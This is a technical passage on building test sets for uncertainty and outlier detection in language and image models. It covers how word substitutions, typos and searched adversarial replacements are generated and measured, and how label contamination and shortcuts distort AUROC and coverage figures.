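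A masked language model, such as BERT, is trained to fill in hidden words, so it can propose replacements that suit the whole sentence. Keeping the original label is safe only if any word that fits leaves the label unchanged. This is false for sentiment, since "dreadful" fits "the last one is ___" as well as "superb" does, but it is more plausible for some other tasks. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) uses this method for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It takes a word that the two sentences share and makes the same replacement in both. For example, "a girl swims in the lake" implies "a girl is in the water", and the implication still holds if "girl" is changed to "boy" in both sentences.

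Zgreabăn and colleagues keep a proposed word only if the masked model gives it a higher probability than the original word, it belongs to the same word class, and it doesn't already occur in the sentence. The last rule prevents "boy" from being replaced with "poodle" in a sentence that already mentions two poodles, where the answer may depend on how many there are. The probability rule alone removed 70–90% of the proposals. It also makes this an unusual kind of noise, because the new sentence may be more probable under a language model than the original, so an uncertainty score that doesn't rise on such text hasn't failed.

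Replacing words with random ones requires no assumption about synonyms, but the label stays correct only if the remaining words still support it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, draw the replacements from passages in the same dataset. Their list contains lowercase alphabetic words of at least three letters that occur at least three times and are not stop words. Any word in the passage can be replaced, including "the" and "of", so the text soon becomes ungrammatical. This suits their purpose, because they want the broken text itself to be a sign that the passage is unreliable. With sentiment data, the random words can also contradict the label. If 5% of the words on the list are negative, five replacements have a 23% chance of adding at least one negative word to a positive review.

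The source of the replacements makes a large difference at the same nominal rate. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the negative log-likelihood of altered text under GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This measure is higher when the model predicts the text worse. It was 3.92 on clean text, and at a replacement rate of 30% it rose to 5.43 with WordNet synonyms, 7.38 with random words, and 8.57 with random tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads.

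All of these methods damage the text in places. Barua and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite whole passages so that they stay fluent but give less and less support for an answer. In one example, the first version clearly shows the brand name on a skier's skis, later versions show only part of it, and the last doesn't mention a brand. These rewrites don't preserve the label, and they suit a different test of whether uncertainty rises when the evidence disappears but the text still looks normal.

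### Character edits and tokens

Character edits imitate typing errors. A person can usually still read the text, but a language model receives it as tokens from a fixed vocabulary rather than letter by letter. A common word is often one token, while an unusual string takes several. For example, a tiny vocabulary might contain "superb", "super", "sup" and the 26 single letters, and a program might split text from left to right, always taking the longest token that matches.

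| Edit | Result | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | superb | superb | 1 |
| Insert a letter | superbn | superb + n | 2 |
| Hit a neighbouring key | supern | super + n | 2 |
| Delete a letter | suprb | sup + r + b | 3 |
| Swap two letters | sueprb | s + u + e + p + r + b | 6 |

Each row has a single typo, but none of the original token remains in the last row. The model can recover the word only if it has learned from similar misspellings. A typo can also add tokens, so one in the first paragraph of a long text may push a word in the last paragraph past the model's length limit and remove it. Chan and colleagues note that such edits also complicate the study of a model's internal features, because the features at a given position may no longer belong to the same word.

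MulTypo, a program by Zhao and colleagues, uses keyboard rules to imitate human typos. It takes neighbouring keys from each language's keyboard layout and swaps two letters only if a typist would use different hands for them. It weights each word by the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word, and it halves that weight after each typo in the word. Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language whether the typos in a sentence looked natural. In English, participants judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, but only 4.8 out of 15 with the same four types of edit and no keyboard rules. Arabic showed no significant difference (6.0 against 6.6). Models also performed better on text with MulTypo errors, so typos generated without keyboard rules probably overstate the harm that real ones do.

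*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) imitates errors from scanned documents with an error probability of 0.15/√|t| for a token t. If |t| is the number of characters and the probability applies once per token, the chance of an error falls from 7.5% for four letters to 5% for nine, the reverse of MulTypo's pattern. If the probability applies separately to every character, 27% of four-letter words and 37% of nine-letter words would contain at least one error. It is therefore hard to reproduce noise from a formula that doesn't specify whether the probability applies per token or per character.

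### How many words change

The simplest way to select positions is to change each eligible word independently with the same probability p. The number of changes in a text with n eligible words then follows a binomial distribution, with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). For the 25-word review with every word eligible and p = 0.2:

- the mean is 25 × 0.2 = 5 changes;
- the standard deviation is √(25 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2;
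- the chance of no change at all is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%.

Of 1,000 such reviews, about four stay unchanged, about 94 get one or two changes, and about 109 get eight or more. The amount of noise therefore varies considerably between reviews with the same setting.

The alternative is to change a fixed number of words, here exactly five in every review. This removes the variation in the amount of noise, which makes it easier to see how an uncertainty score responds to it. But rounding causes problems in short texts. At 20%, a two-word text never changes (0.4 rounds to 0), and a three-word text always has a third of its words changed (0.6 rounds to 1). Independent draws keep the average at 20% for any length, but they leave 51% of three-word texts unchanged. Redrawing until at least one word changes would raise the average share for three-word texts from 20% to 41%.

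Barua and colleagues change a fixed number of words at each noise rate. They shuffle the word positions of each passage once and draw one replacement for each position. At a rate of 0.2 they change the first fifth of the shuffled positions, and at 0.4 they change the first two fifths, including all the earlier changes. Because the levels are nested, any difference between two levels comes from added noise rather than from a new random draw. Independent draws can also be nested if the tester gives each word one random number between 0 and 1, reuses it at every level, and changes the word whenever its number is below p.

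A setting of 0.2 often alters much more or much less than 20% of the text. The next table shows the average share of the example review altered under different rules.

| What the 0.2 controls | Words changed |
|---|---|
| The chance for each word, all 25 eligible | 20% |
| The chance for each word, 12 eligible | 9.6% |
| The same, but only 9 of the 12 have a usable synonym | 7.2% |
| A severity that multiplies a maximum chance of 50% per word | 10% |
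| The chance for each letter | 57% |

The last figure is so high because changing any letter changes the word, and a five-letter word stays unchanged with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Chan and colleagues apply their rate to each character for typos and to each word for random words. At 5%, typos surprisingly raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood more than random words did, from 3.92 to 5.91 compared with 4.67. The difference in units helps to explain this, because 5% per letter would alter about 19% of the words in the example review, nearly four times as many as 5% per word.

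*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of words that each noise setting actually altered. At a setting of 0.3, typos altered 27% of words, and removing punctuation and capitals altered 16%. At 1.0, typos altered only 76%, partly because the typo rule skips words of one or two letters. The punctuation rule lowercases text only at settings of 0.3 and above, so the share of altered words jumps from 2% at 0.1 to 16% at 0.3. On a plot of results against the nominal setting, this jump would look like a sudden weakness in the model.

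### Random and searched replacements

The methods so far change words at random. A tester can instead search for the changes that do the most damage. Rawal and Toneva divide such a search into four parts: a transformation (such as synonym replacement), constraints (such as no stop words), a goal, and a method for exploring the possible changes.

Suppose each of the 12 eligible words in the review has 25 possible replacements, giving 300 ways to change one word. If three of these lead the model to answer "negative", a random change causes this error 1% of the time, while a search through all 300 always finds a change that does. The random test estimates how often ordinary noise causes an error. The search shows whether someone who wants an error can get one, so it is the relevant test for spam filters and other systems that people try to evade. An uncertainty method can do well on the random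 test and badly on the search, especially if the search looks for errors that the model makes with high confidence.

Calling random replacement an "attack", or quoting a searched failure rate as the effect of typos, confuses random noise with deliberately chosen changes. A fair comparison of the two also has to change the same positions. Chan and colleagues do this with a method based on HotFlip, which uses the model's gradients to estimate which tokens would harm the prediction most. At each randomly selected position, they shortlist 50 tokens, try them, and keep the most harmful one if it makes the prediction worse. They then put a random token in the same position of a control text. The searched tokens disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six models tested (four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models). Since the number and location of the changes are the same,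 the extra damage must come from the choice of token.

Because a search uses one model's outputs, the resulting texts are especially hard for that model. Testing a second model on them favours the second model, so the tester should run the search again for each model. Rawal and Toneva instead search for changes that keep a reference model's probabilities as close as possible to the original ones, then check whether the same changes also have little effect on other models. This is a sensible way to compare models, but reporting the reference model's accuracy on those texts would make it look far too robust.

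### Noise levels in recent studies

Published studies differ in both the noise rate and the unit of text it applies to. *Beyond Semantics* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty methods on social media posts about mental health, giving each character a chance of a typo. *Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) tests whether a language model's accuracy falls as noise rises. It sets the probability of altering each token by multiplying a maximum probability by the noise severity.

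| Study | What the setting controls | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | typos as a share of the number of words | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 |
| Barua and colleagues | share of words replaced | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Ryu and colleagues | chance for each word or punctuation mark | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 |
| Ruan and colleagues | chance for each character | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 |
| Khomiakov and Frellsen | fraction of a maximum chance for each token | between 0 and 1 |

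The noise rates used by Ruan and colleagues are not the mildest, though they look it, because they apply to each character. In the 25-word review, a rate of 0.05 alters about 19% of words and a rate of 0.25 alters about 66%. Their uncertainty method still ranked its errors better than the alternatives across this range, but most of the range is probably noisier than what people type.

Ryu and colleagues try to relate their noise levels to real writing. They treat 0.3 as their closest setting to authentic text, citing a 2014 study by Lyddy and colleagues in which roughly a quarter of the words in university students' text messages departed from standard spelling. With typos alone, 0.3 altered 27% of words, which is close to that rate. They call their combined condition, which applies informal spelling, typos and missing punctuation in turn, the closest to real user text, but at 0.3 it altered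 47% of words, almost twice the rate in the messages. At 0.1 it altered 21%, which is closer.

The figure of a quarter of words doesn't show that people mistype one word in four, because a nonstandard spelling can be deliberate, such as "u" for "you". Ryu and colleagues also cite a finding that about a quarter of the words on Twitter are missing from a standard vocabulary, but so are 17% of the words in edited English, a difference of only about 8 percentage points. They acknowledge that they did not match the mix of error types to a collection of real texts.

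Even so, their results show that moderate noise can matter. They asked four language models to judge whether a passage supported one of two people or neither, first on clean text and then on noisy versions. With typos at 0.3, the share of changed verdicts ranged from 1.2% for Gemma-4-12B to 10.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama moved from "neither" to one of the people 240 times and in the opposite direction only twice. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 30 and 24. In the weaker model, noise mostly moved verdicts away from the neutral answer, which a cautious system would need when a text is hard to read. Changing the random seed made little difference. Under combined noise at 0.3, Llama changed between 10.9% and 12.4% of its verdicts across four seeds.

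The same level of noise can also harm performance much more on some tasks and texts than on others. Zhao and colleagues found that a 10% typo rate lowered the average score of the Qwen models on a reading comprehension test from over 50 to around 45, but barely affected them on natural language inference. Khomiakov and Frellsen fitted a straight line to the accuracy of GPT-5 mini on four sentiment datasets. Over the full severity scale, the fitted accuracy fell by 21 percentage points on IMDB film reviews and by 42 points, the steepest fall of the four, on SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews. Length is a better explanation for this gap than the number of classes, because a long review repeats its verdict in many places, while a sentence may state it only once. Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that IMDB holds up because it has only two classes, so guessing already gives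 50%, but SST-2 also has two classes.

A tester who wants realistic noise should first measure the share of words that contain errors in texts like those the system will receive. Checking one word from each of 400 separate messages is enough to estimate an error rate near 25% to within about 4 percentage points. The tester can then adjust the noise setting until the share of altered words in the log matches this rate, and report that share next to the setting.

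## Making outlier test sets from real data

Unlike a noisy input, which keeps its label, an outlier must not belong to any of the task's classes. Many published outlier sets fail this requirement because they contain inputs from those classes. Others differ from the ordinary inputs in image size or text length, so a method can detect them from that difference alone, even if it can't detect new classes.

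### Four sources of outliers

| Source | Photographs (cat, dog, fox) | Text | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A held-out class | Train on cats and dogs only, then test on foxes | Train a news sorter without sport, then test on sport | Whether the method notices a new class |
| Another dataset | Bridges | Recipes given to a model for film reviews | Any difference between the two collections |
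| Out-of-scope requests | A user's photograph of a rabbit | "Will it rain tomorrow?" sent to a banking assistant | Mistakes that real users will cause |
| Heavy perturbation | A cat cut into small squares and shuffled | A review with all its meaningful words replaced | Whether the method notices that the content has gone |

Held-out foxes come from the same collection as the cats and dogs, so they share its cameras, image sizes and compression, and differ almost only in class. However, the tester must train a new model, and the result depends on which classes are held out. In *Text Meets Topology*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) hold out classes in networks of linked texts, such as papers that cite each other. In one network, Cora, they hold out three of the seven topics. There are 35 ways to choose three, and a single random choice may be unusually easy or hard, so they also ask a language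 model to pick one set of topics that resemble the remaining ones and another set that don't.

Taking outliers from another dataset is attractive for large image models because it needs no retraining, but the two datasets usually differ in many ways besides class.

Out-of-scope requests are the most realistic source of outliers because people phrase them much like the requests the system can handle. Someone still has to check each one against the full list of labels to confirm that none fits. For a banking assistant with a "check balance" label, "Will it rain tomorrow?" is clearly out of scope, but "Can I afford a holiday?" is debatable.

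Shuffling the pieces of a photograph keeps every pixel, so its overall colours and brightness don't change. How much of the subject stays recognisable depends on the size of the pieces. Cutting a 224 × 224 image into 56-pixel squares gives 16 pieces, one of which may still show a cat's whole face, while 14-pixel squares give 256 pieces that show little but fur. The cuts also create a grid of sharp edges, and a method might detect those rather than the loss of the cat. Drawing a faint grid over some intact photographs is a simple way to check for this.

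Replacing many of the words in a film review causes a similar problem. Replacement words from other film reviews can accidentally give the text a new label, while words from recipes remove the topic along with the opinion.

### Near and far outliers

Researchers call an outlier near if it is related to the task's classes and far if it isn't. For the animal model, a wolf is a near outlier and a bridge is a far one. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, for which X-rays of bones are near outliers and handwritten digits are far ones.

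Most methods score well on far outliers because these differ from ordinary inputs in so many ways that detecting any one difference is enough. A bridge lacks a dog's fur, eyes and legs, but a wolf has them all. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary input, with ties counted as half. For example, method A might have an AUROC of 0.98 on bridges and 0.64 on wolves, and method B 0.92 and 0.76. If 80% of the outliers are bridges and the rest are wolves, A scores higher overall, 0.91 to 0.89. If half are wolves, B scores higher, 0.84 to 0.81. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of outliers, which testers often choose without thinking about it.

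Real results vary even more between classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested outlier detectors for ImageNet classifiers on 64 outlier classes. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary images, then counted how many outliers it also accepted. Their best detector on average, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions, which is a mistake many people would make. But it also accepted 84% of donuts, often as bagels, and 69% of plates of spaghetti bolognese, often as carbonara. Replacing the largest softmax probability with the largest raw output lowered the average share of accepted outliers, but mainly on the easier classes. The average alone doesn't show such differences, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class.

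Far outliers are worth including too, because some methods that do well on near outliers fail badly on far ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 sets of very simple images, such as plain black or white ones, which a camera might produce if it broke or something covered the lens. With ConvNeXt, another image network, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image as ordinary, while one using the largest softmax probability rejected them all. They suggest treating these sets as pass-or-fail checks, which a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the images, and leaving them out of the average. That seems right, because a detector that accepts a black image needs fixing even if it does well on other outliers.

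The boundary between near and far is vague, especially for text. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, call the distinction somewhat arbitrary, since a text can differ from the training data in language, dialect, author or genre. An outlier can also be near in one respect and far in another, as with a charcoal drawing of a wolf that is close to the task in class but not in appearance. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats class and appearance as separate axes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) grades images on both, with eight levels each, for 64 groups. An image's level depends on its distance to the nearest ordinary image. These grades are more informative than a near/far split, but the distances come from a network's features, so using another network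 might change an image's grade.

### Shortcuts that give outliers away

Suppose the animal photographs come from good cameras, but the bridge photographs are 64 × 64 thumbnails that the tester enlarged to 224 × 224, which makes them all blurry. A method that only responds to blur will separate the two sets almost perfectly, but it will also flag every blurry cat as an outlier. Its high AUROC does not show whether it can recognise a new class.

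| Shortcut | How it arises | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | One set was enlarged, the other shrunk | Start from originals of similar size and use the same resizing and cropping |
| File compression | One set was saved as JPEG at low quality | Take both sets from one source, or shrink both heavily before use |
| Colour and brightness | One set was taken indoors | Select outliers with a similar spread of average colour and brightness |
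| Text length | Short requests against long articles | Select outliers with the same distribution of lengths |
| Spelling and punctuation | Edited news against tweets | Use texts from the same platform |
| Topic | Film reviews against recipes | Use texts about films that express no opinion |

Converting every image to PNG does not solve the compression problem, because JPEG artifacts remain in the pixels. In text, topic is often the hardest shortcut to remove, since a film-review model can flag a recipe as an outlier just because it contains "oven". A better outlier is "The film runs for 112 minutes and opens on Friday", which is about a film but gives no verdict.

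Matching the lengths of outlier texts to those of ordinary reviews is straightforward but can mean discarding a lot of data. Suppose 20% of the ordinary reviews have fewer than 20 words, 50% have 20 to 60, and 30% have more. The tester has 1,000 outlier texts, of which 600 are short, 300 medium and 100 long. The 100 long texts must make up 30% of the matched set, so it can hold at most 333 texts (about 67 short, 167 medium and 100 long, with rounding), and the other two-thirds of the outliers are discarded.

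After matching, the tester can check how well the shortcut alone separates the sets by ranking all the texts by length, or all the images by sharpness, and computing the AUROC of that ranking. A value near 0.5 means that the shortcut no longer helps on its own. If length alone still reaches 0.80, an AUROC of 0.85 for an uncertainty score is very little evidence that the score detects more than length.

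Some benchmarks include this kind of control. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave their simple images the same sizes and file formats as randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) matches the style of the outliers to that of the ordinary images, so that methods can't tell them apart by style.

Yang and colleagues go further by making appearance misleading. They train a model on MNIST, a set of plain handwritten digits. In the test, the model should accept digits from two other sources and reject items of clothing in the same style as MNIST. A method that relies on style will tend to get both wrong. They tried a well-regarded score based on the network's raw outputs, and it accepted almost everything, including outliers that looked completely different.

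### A worked comparison of three text sets

Ulmer and colleagues checked their test texts more carefully than most researchers do. To compare uncertainty methods in three languages, they measured how far each unusual test set differed from the training data in length, labels and perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain as if it gave 50 tokens equal probability. They calculated perplexity with a simple model that predicts each token from the two before it.

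| | English | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sort voice commands by purpose | Find names in news text | Label each word's part of speech |
| Unusual texts | 1,000 out-of-scope commands | 109 tweets | 2,122 texts from hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry |
| Length compared with training | Very similar | Noticeably different, with many very long texts | Noticeably different |
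| Labels | None applies | Similar proportions | Proportions differ more |
| Perplexity, training text | 32 | 113 | 116 |
| Perplexity, ordinary test text | 53 | 419 | 1,375 |
| Perplexity, unusual text | 120 | 524 | 1,285 |
| Best AUROC | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Ordinary test text is a fairer baseline for the perplexity of the unusual texts than the training text, because the language model learned from the training text and any new text will look strange beside it. The unusual texts have 2.3 times the perplexity of ordinary test text in English and 1.3 times in Danish. In Finnish, their perplexity is slightly lower than that of ordinary test text, so it can't be used to show that they are unusual. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that Finnish is an exception because its word formation produces many rare forms. Relative to the training text, the ratios are 11 for Finnish, 4.7 for Danish and 3.8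 for English.

The more important difference is in the labels row. Only the English set consists of outliers as defined here. The Danish and Finnish sets are examples of covariate shift, where the kind of text changes but the labels still apply. A tweet still contains names, and every word in a Finnish poem still has a part of speech. An AUROC of 0.67 on the Finnish texts is therefore not obviously a failure, because the ensemble that achieved it labelled 75% of words correctly on those texts, compared with 81% on ordinary ones. A score that ranked every hospital record above every ordinary sentence would overstate how much riskier those records were.

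The Danish results contain what looks like a shortcut. One of the models, a version of BERT with a different output layer, largely failed to learn the task, and its average accuracy over five runs was only 22%. Yet its uncertainty separated tweets from news with an average AUROC of 0.86, as well as the BERT models that had learned to find names. It must have been responding to something other than the difficulty of finding names, perhaps the informal writing. (With only 109 tweets, all the Danish figures are also rather imprecise.)

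The English set is the most convincing of the three. Its commands are about as long as the ordinary ones, so length can't explain the AUROC of 0.92. Unfamiliar words could still contribute to it, as the higher perplexity suggests, but requests for something new nearly always use some new words.

### Outlier sets that contain the task's own classes

The opposite mistake is to include ordinary inputs among the outliers. ImageNet is especially prone to this because its 1,000 classes include many everyday things. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as an outlier only if it shows no object from any of these classes, even in the background. They distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the supposed outlier class overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In incidental contamination, the outlier class doesn't overlap with any ImageNet class,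 but a particular image contains an ImageNet object, such as a zebra in a set of striped textures.

To measure the problem, they looked through 400 random images from each of the popular test sets and ignored any unclear ones. The table gives some of their results, along with the AUROC that a perfect detector would get.

| Test set | Share showing an ImageNet class | AUROC of a perfect detector |
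|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 0.72 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy half | 53.4% | 0.73 |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard half | 41.6% | 0.79 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 0.87 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 0.90 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 0.99 |

The last column follows from the definition of AUROC. Suppose 20% of the supposed outliers are really ordinary inputs. A perfect detector gives the other 80% higher scores than any ordinary input, so it wins all of those comparisons. It scores the remaining 20% just like other ordinary inputs, so it wins half of those. The AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. In general, with a share c of ordinary inputs among the outliers,

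measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + c × 0.5,

provided that the detector treats them like any other ordinary inputs. The formula also shrinks the differences between methods. True values of 0.95 and 0.90 become 0.86 and 0.82 when c is 20%.

Contamination can reverse a ranking, because a weak model may not recognise the ordinary object. In one photograph, a flying fox (a large bat) hangs in front of oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. The vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success. Suppose a good detector has an AUROC of 0.97 on real outliers and treats the contaminated 20% as ordinary. Its measured AUROC is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.88. A worse detector that has an AUROC of 0.90 on both kinds of image would appear to beat it.

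Contamination had a large effect on published results. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their sample of Species, the share of outliers that the vision transformer wrongly accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points with the largest softmax probability and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Cleaning the data helped the Mahalanobis distance, the better method, more on both datasets. Over 85% of one strong detector's apparent mistakes on Species were images that contained an ImageNet object.

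Their own dataset, NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They compared the definition of each candidate class with those of the ImageNet classes. They accepted the northern elephant seal because it isn't a sea lion, but rejected the Sumatran orangutan because "orangutan" is one of the names of an ImageNet class. They then inspected every image themselves, with a network's five best guesses displayed beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They deleted any image that showed even part of an ImageNet object, any doubtful case, and any image that didn't show the outlier itself, such as a photograph of animal tracks.

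They argue that software cannot replace this work, because a program that could find every contaminated image would already have solved the problem that the test poses. However, they are more likely to have overlooked an object that the network also missed, and removing every doubtful image excludes some of the hardest ones that a system in use would face. They also didn't choose the 64 classes at random, so the average over them doesn't estimate how often a detector would fail in practice. Still, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO as a reliable benchmark, along with ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-curated set with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

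A tester with a smaller task can copy the method with little effort. For the animal model, the tester would check the bridge images for animals, such as a dog being walked. If a check of 400 random images finds no contamination, the true share is probably below 0.75%. Text outliers need the same check. A recipe is an outlier for the film-review model, but recipe websites contain many comments such as "best brownies I have ever made", which a careful person would label positive.

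### Is a damaged input out of distribution?

Researchers often say "out of distribution" instead of "outlier", but they disagree about whether the phrase covers noisy inputs. Wang and colleagues use it to include them. In one test, they replace words in papers' titles and abstracts, product descriptions and other texts with WordNet synonyms or antonyms, add a typo to each replacement, and count the results as out of distribution. In one example about language processing, "recent advances" becomes "ancient advances" and "enabled" becomes "disabled". The sentence is now nonsense, but a careful person asked to name the paper's topic would still say language processing, so it is a noisy input rather than an outlier.

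They set the share of words to replace to 100%, since academic texts contain few words with suitable replacements. This setting also makes the change look more drastic than it is, because their procedure neither replaces a word nor adds a typo to it if WordNet has no alternative. Most technical terms have no antonym, so an altered abstract may keep nearly all the words that identify its topic.

Yang and colleagues take the opposite view, which they call full-spectrum detection. They argue that a method should reject inputs from new classes but accept changes in contrast, lighting or viewpoint, because a model should handle data that looks different from its training data. Their COVID-19 test includes chest X-rays from other hospitals, and a system that rejected those could be used only at the hospital that trained it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), another benchmark for image models, also counts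 a blurry photograph of a dog as in distribution.

How a test defines an outlier can decide which method performs best. For example, a test might contain equal numbers of clean cat photos, grainy cat photos and bridge photos. Detector A gives low scores to the clean cat photos and equally high scores to everything else, while Detector B gives high scores only to the bridge photos. Detector A performs better if the grainy cat photos count as outliers, and Detector B performs better if only the bridge photos do.

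| What counts as out of distribution | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| Grainy cats and bridges | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bridges only | 0.75 | 1.00 |

An average over both kinds of test doesn't show how well a method does on either one. The main results of Wang and colleagues combine held-out topics, altered texts, rearranged links and, for one network, papers from later years. On that network, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.35, so it could have detected new topics very well or not at all.

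The full-spectrum view is better for deciding what counts as an outlier, because it depends on whether a label applies. It is less convincing as a rule for what a system should do. Yang and colleagues want a model for small photographs to accept the images in CIFAR-10-C, but some are so heavily damaged that the model may well misclassify them, and accepting a recognisable cat is no use if the model then labels it a dog. Detecting changes in appearance may also be useful in itself. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* points out that a system used at night may perform worse even when all the classes are familiar.

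Reporting the groups separately avoids most of this dispute. Evaluators can then check whether bridges get higher uncertainty scores than ordinary photographs, and whether the grainy cats that the model gets wrong get higher scores than those it gets right.

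## Checking that altered inputs keep their labels and are new to the model

Testers who alter inputs usually keep the old labels, because relabelling thousands of images or texts takes too long. If an alteration makes some of those labels wrong, correct answers count as errors. Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set have become wrong. A conformal method covers the label that is now true 90% of the time on every kind of item, but on the spoiled items its sets contain the outdated label only 20% of the time. Measured coverage is

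0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%.

The method appears to miss its target by seven points, although it meets it.

Wrong labels also favour methods that produce large sets. If a second method has the same 90% coverage of true labels but its sets contain the outdated label 60% of the time, its measured coverage is 87%. Putting equally faulty items in the calibration set only hides the problem, because measured coverage returns to 90% but is now coverage of the recorded labels, a tenth of which are wrong.

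A claim about how an uncertainty method handles unfamiliar inputs also requires checking that the inputs are new to the model. If a model was trained on millions of blurry photographs, a test on blur shows little about how the method handles kinds of damage absent from its training data. Familiar noise is still worth testing when users will send it, but a claim about familiar noise needs different evidence from a claim about unfamiliar inputs.

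### Replaced words that change the meaning

Many programs that take synonyms from WordNet ignore which sense of a word fits the text. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) measured how often this produces a synonym for the wrong sense. They used 4,140 news texts in which a search program called PWWS had replaced words until a BERT classifier got the topic wrong. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms for the sense used in the text and 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the original word.

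Their example is a review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" in the sense of pushing for something. Substituting "urge" gives "I highly urge it", which hardly makes sense. The 75.4% is approximate, because a program identified the senses and such programs make mistakes. WordNet also divides meanings finely, so a synonym for a closely related sense may be acceptable.

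Chiang and Lee also examined three other sources of replacements, taking 30 candidates per word from each and sorting them with WordNet.

| Average number of words out of 30 | Nearest words in an embedding | BERT, original word hidden | BERT, original word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
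| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

The embedding yields no opposites because its makers adjusted it to move opposites apart. The last row probably includes some usable words that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms. Chiang and Lee describe the words in that row as mostly unrelated, but nobody rated them. A tester who draws at random from any of these lists will rarely get a true synonym.

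Automatic filters miss many word substitutions that change a text's meaning or make it ungrammatical. Chiang and Lee tested whether the cosine similarity of word embeddings could separate synonyms that fit a word's meaning in context from other substitutes. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect filter gets 1, it scored 0.98 when the other substitutes were opposites, but only 0.63 when they were synonyms for a different sense of the word. Comparing whole sentences worked no better, because replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as little as replacing them with synonyms did. They also tested LanguageTool, a grammar checker, on 1,039 news texts in which they had put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. It reported an average of 0.97 errors per text.

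### What readers thought of the replacements

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people whether the changes in altered reviews preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. Reviews altered by TextFooler, a widely used search program, averaged 3.28, and those from an older program averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's verdict changed from positive to negative, but a careful person might well judge the altered review negative too.

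They then required replacements to be much more similar to the original words and added a grammar checker. On three review datasets, the ratings rose to 4.06, 3.94 and 4.18, and the search succeeded on only 5–14% of reviews, down from 85–93%. Much of the model's apparent weakness therefore came from loose filters. An average of 4 is still a lenient standard for a test set, because half the texts could score 5 and the other half 3.

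Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people rate single word replacements by four search programs on a scale from 1 to 7. For each program, people rated 100 word pairs shown alone and another 100 shown within a short stretch of text. PWWS averaged 3.83 for words alone but only 2.70 in context, which supports Chiang and Lee's finding that its synonyms often have the wrong sense. TextFooler scored highest in context, averaging 3.47, but only 24% of its replacements scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). BAE, which takes candidates from BERT and requires high sentence similarity, scored lowest, averaging 1.85.

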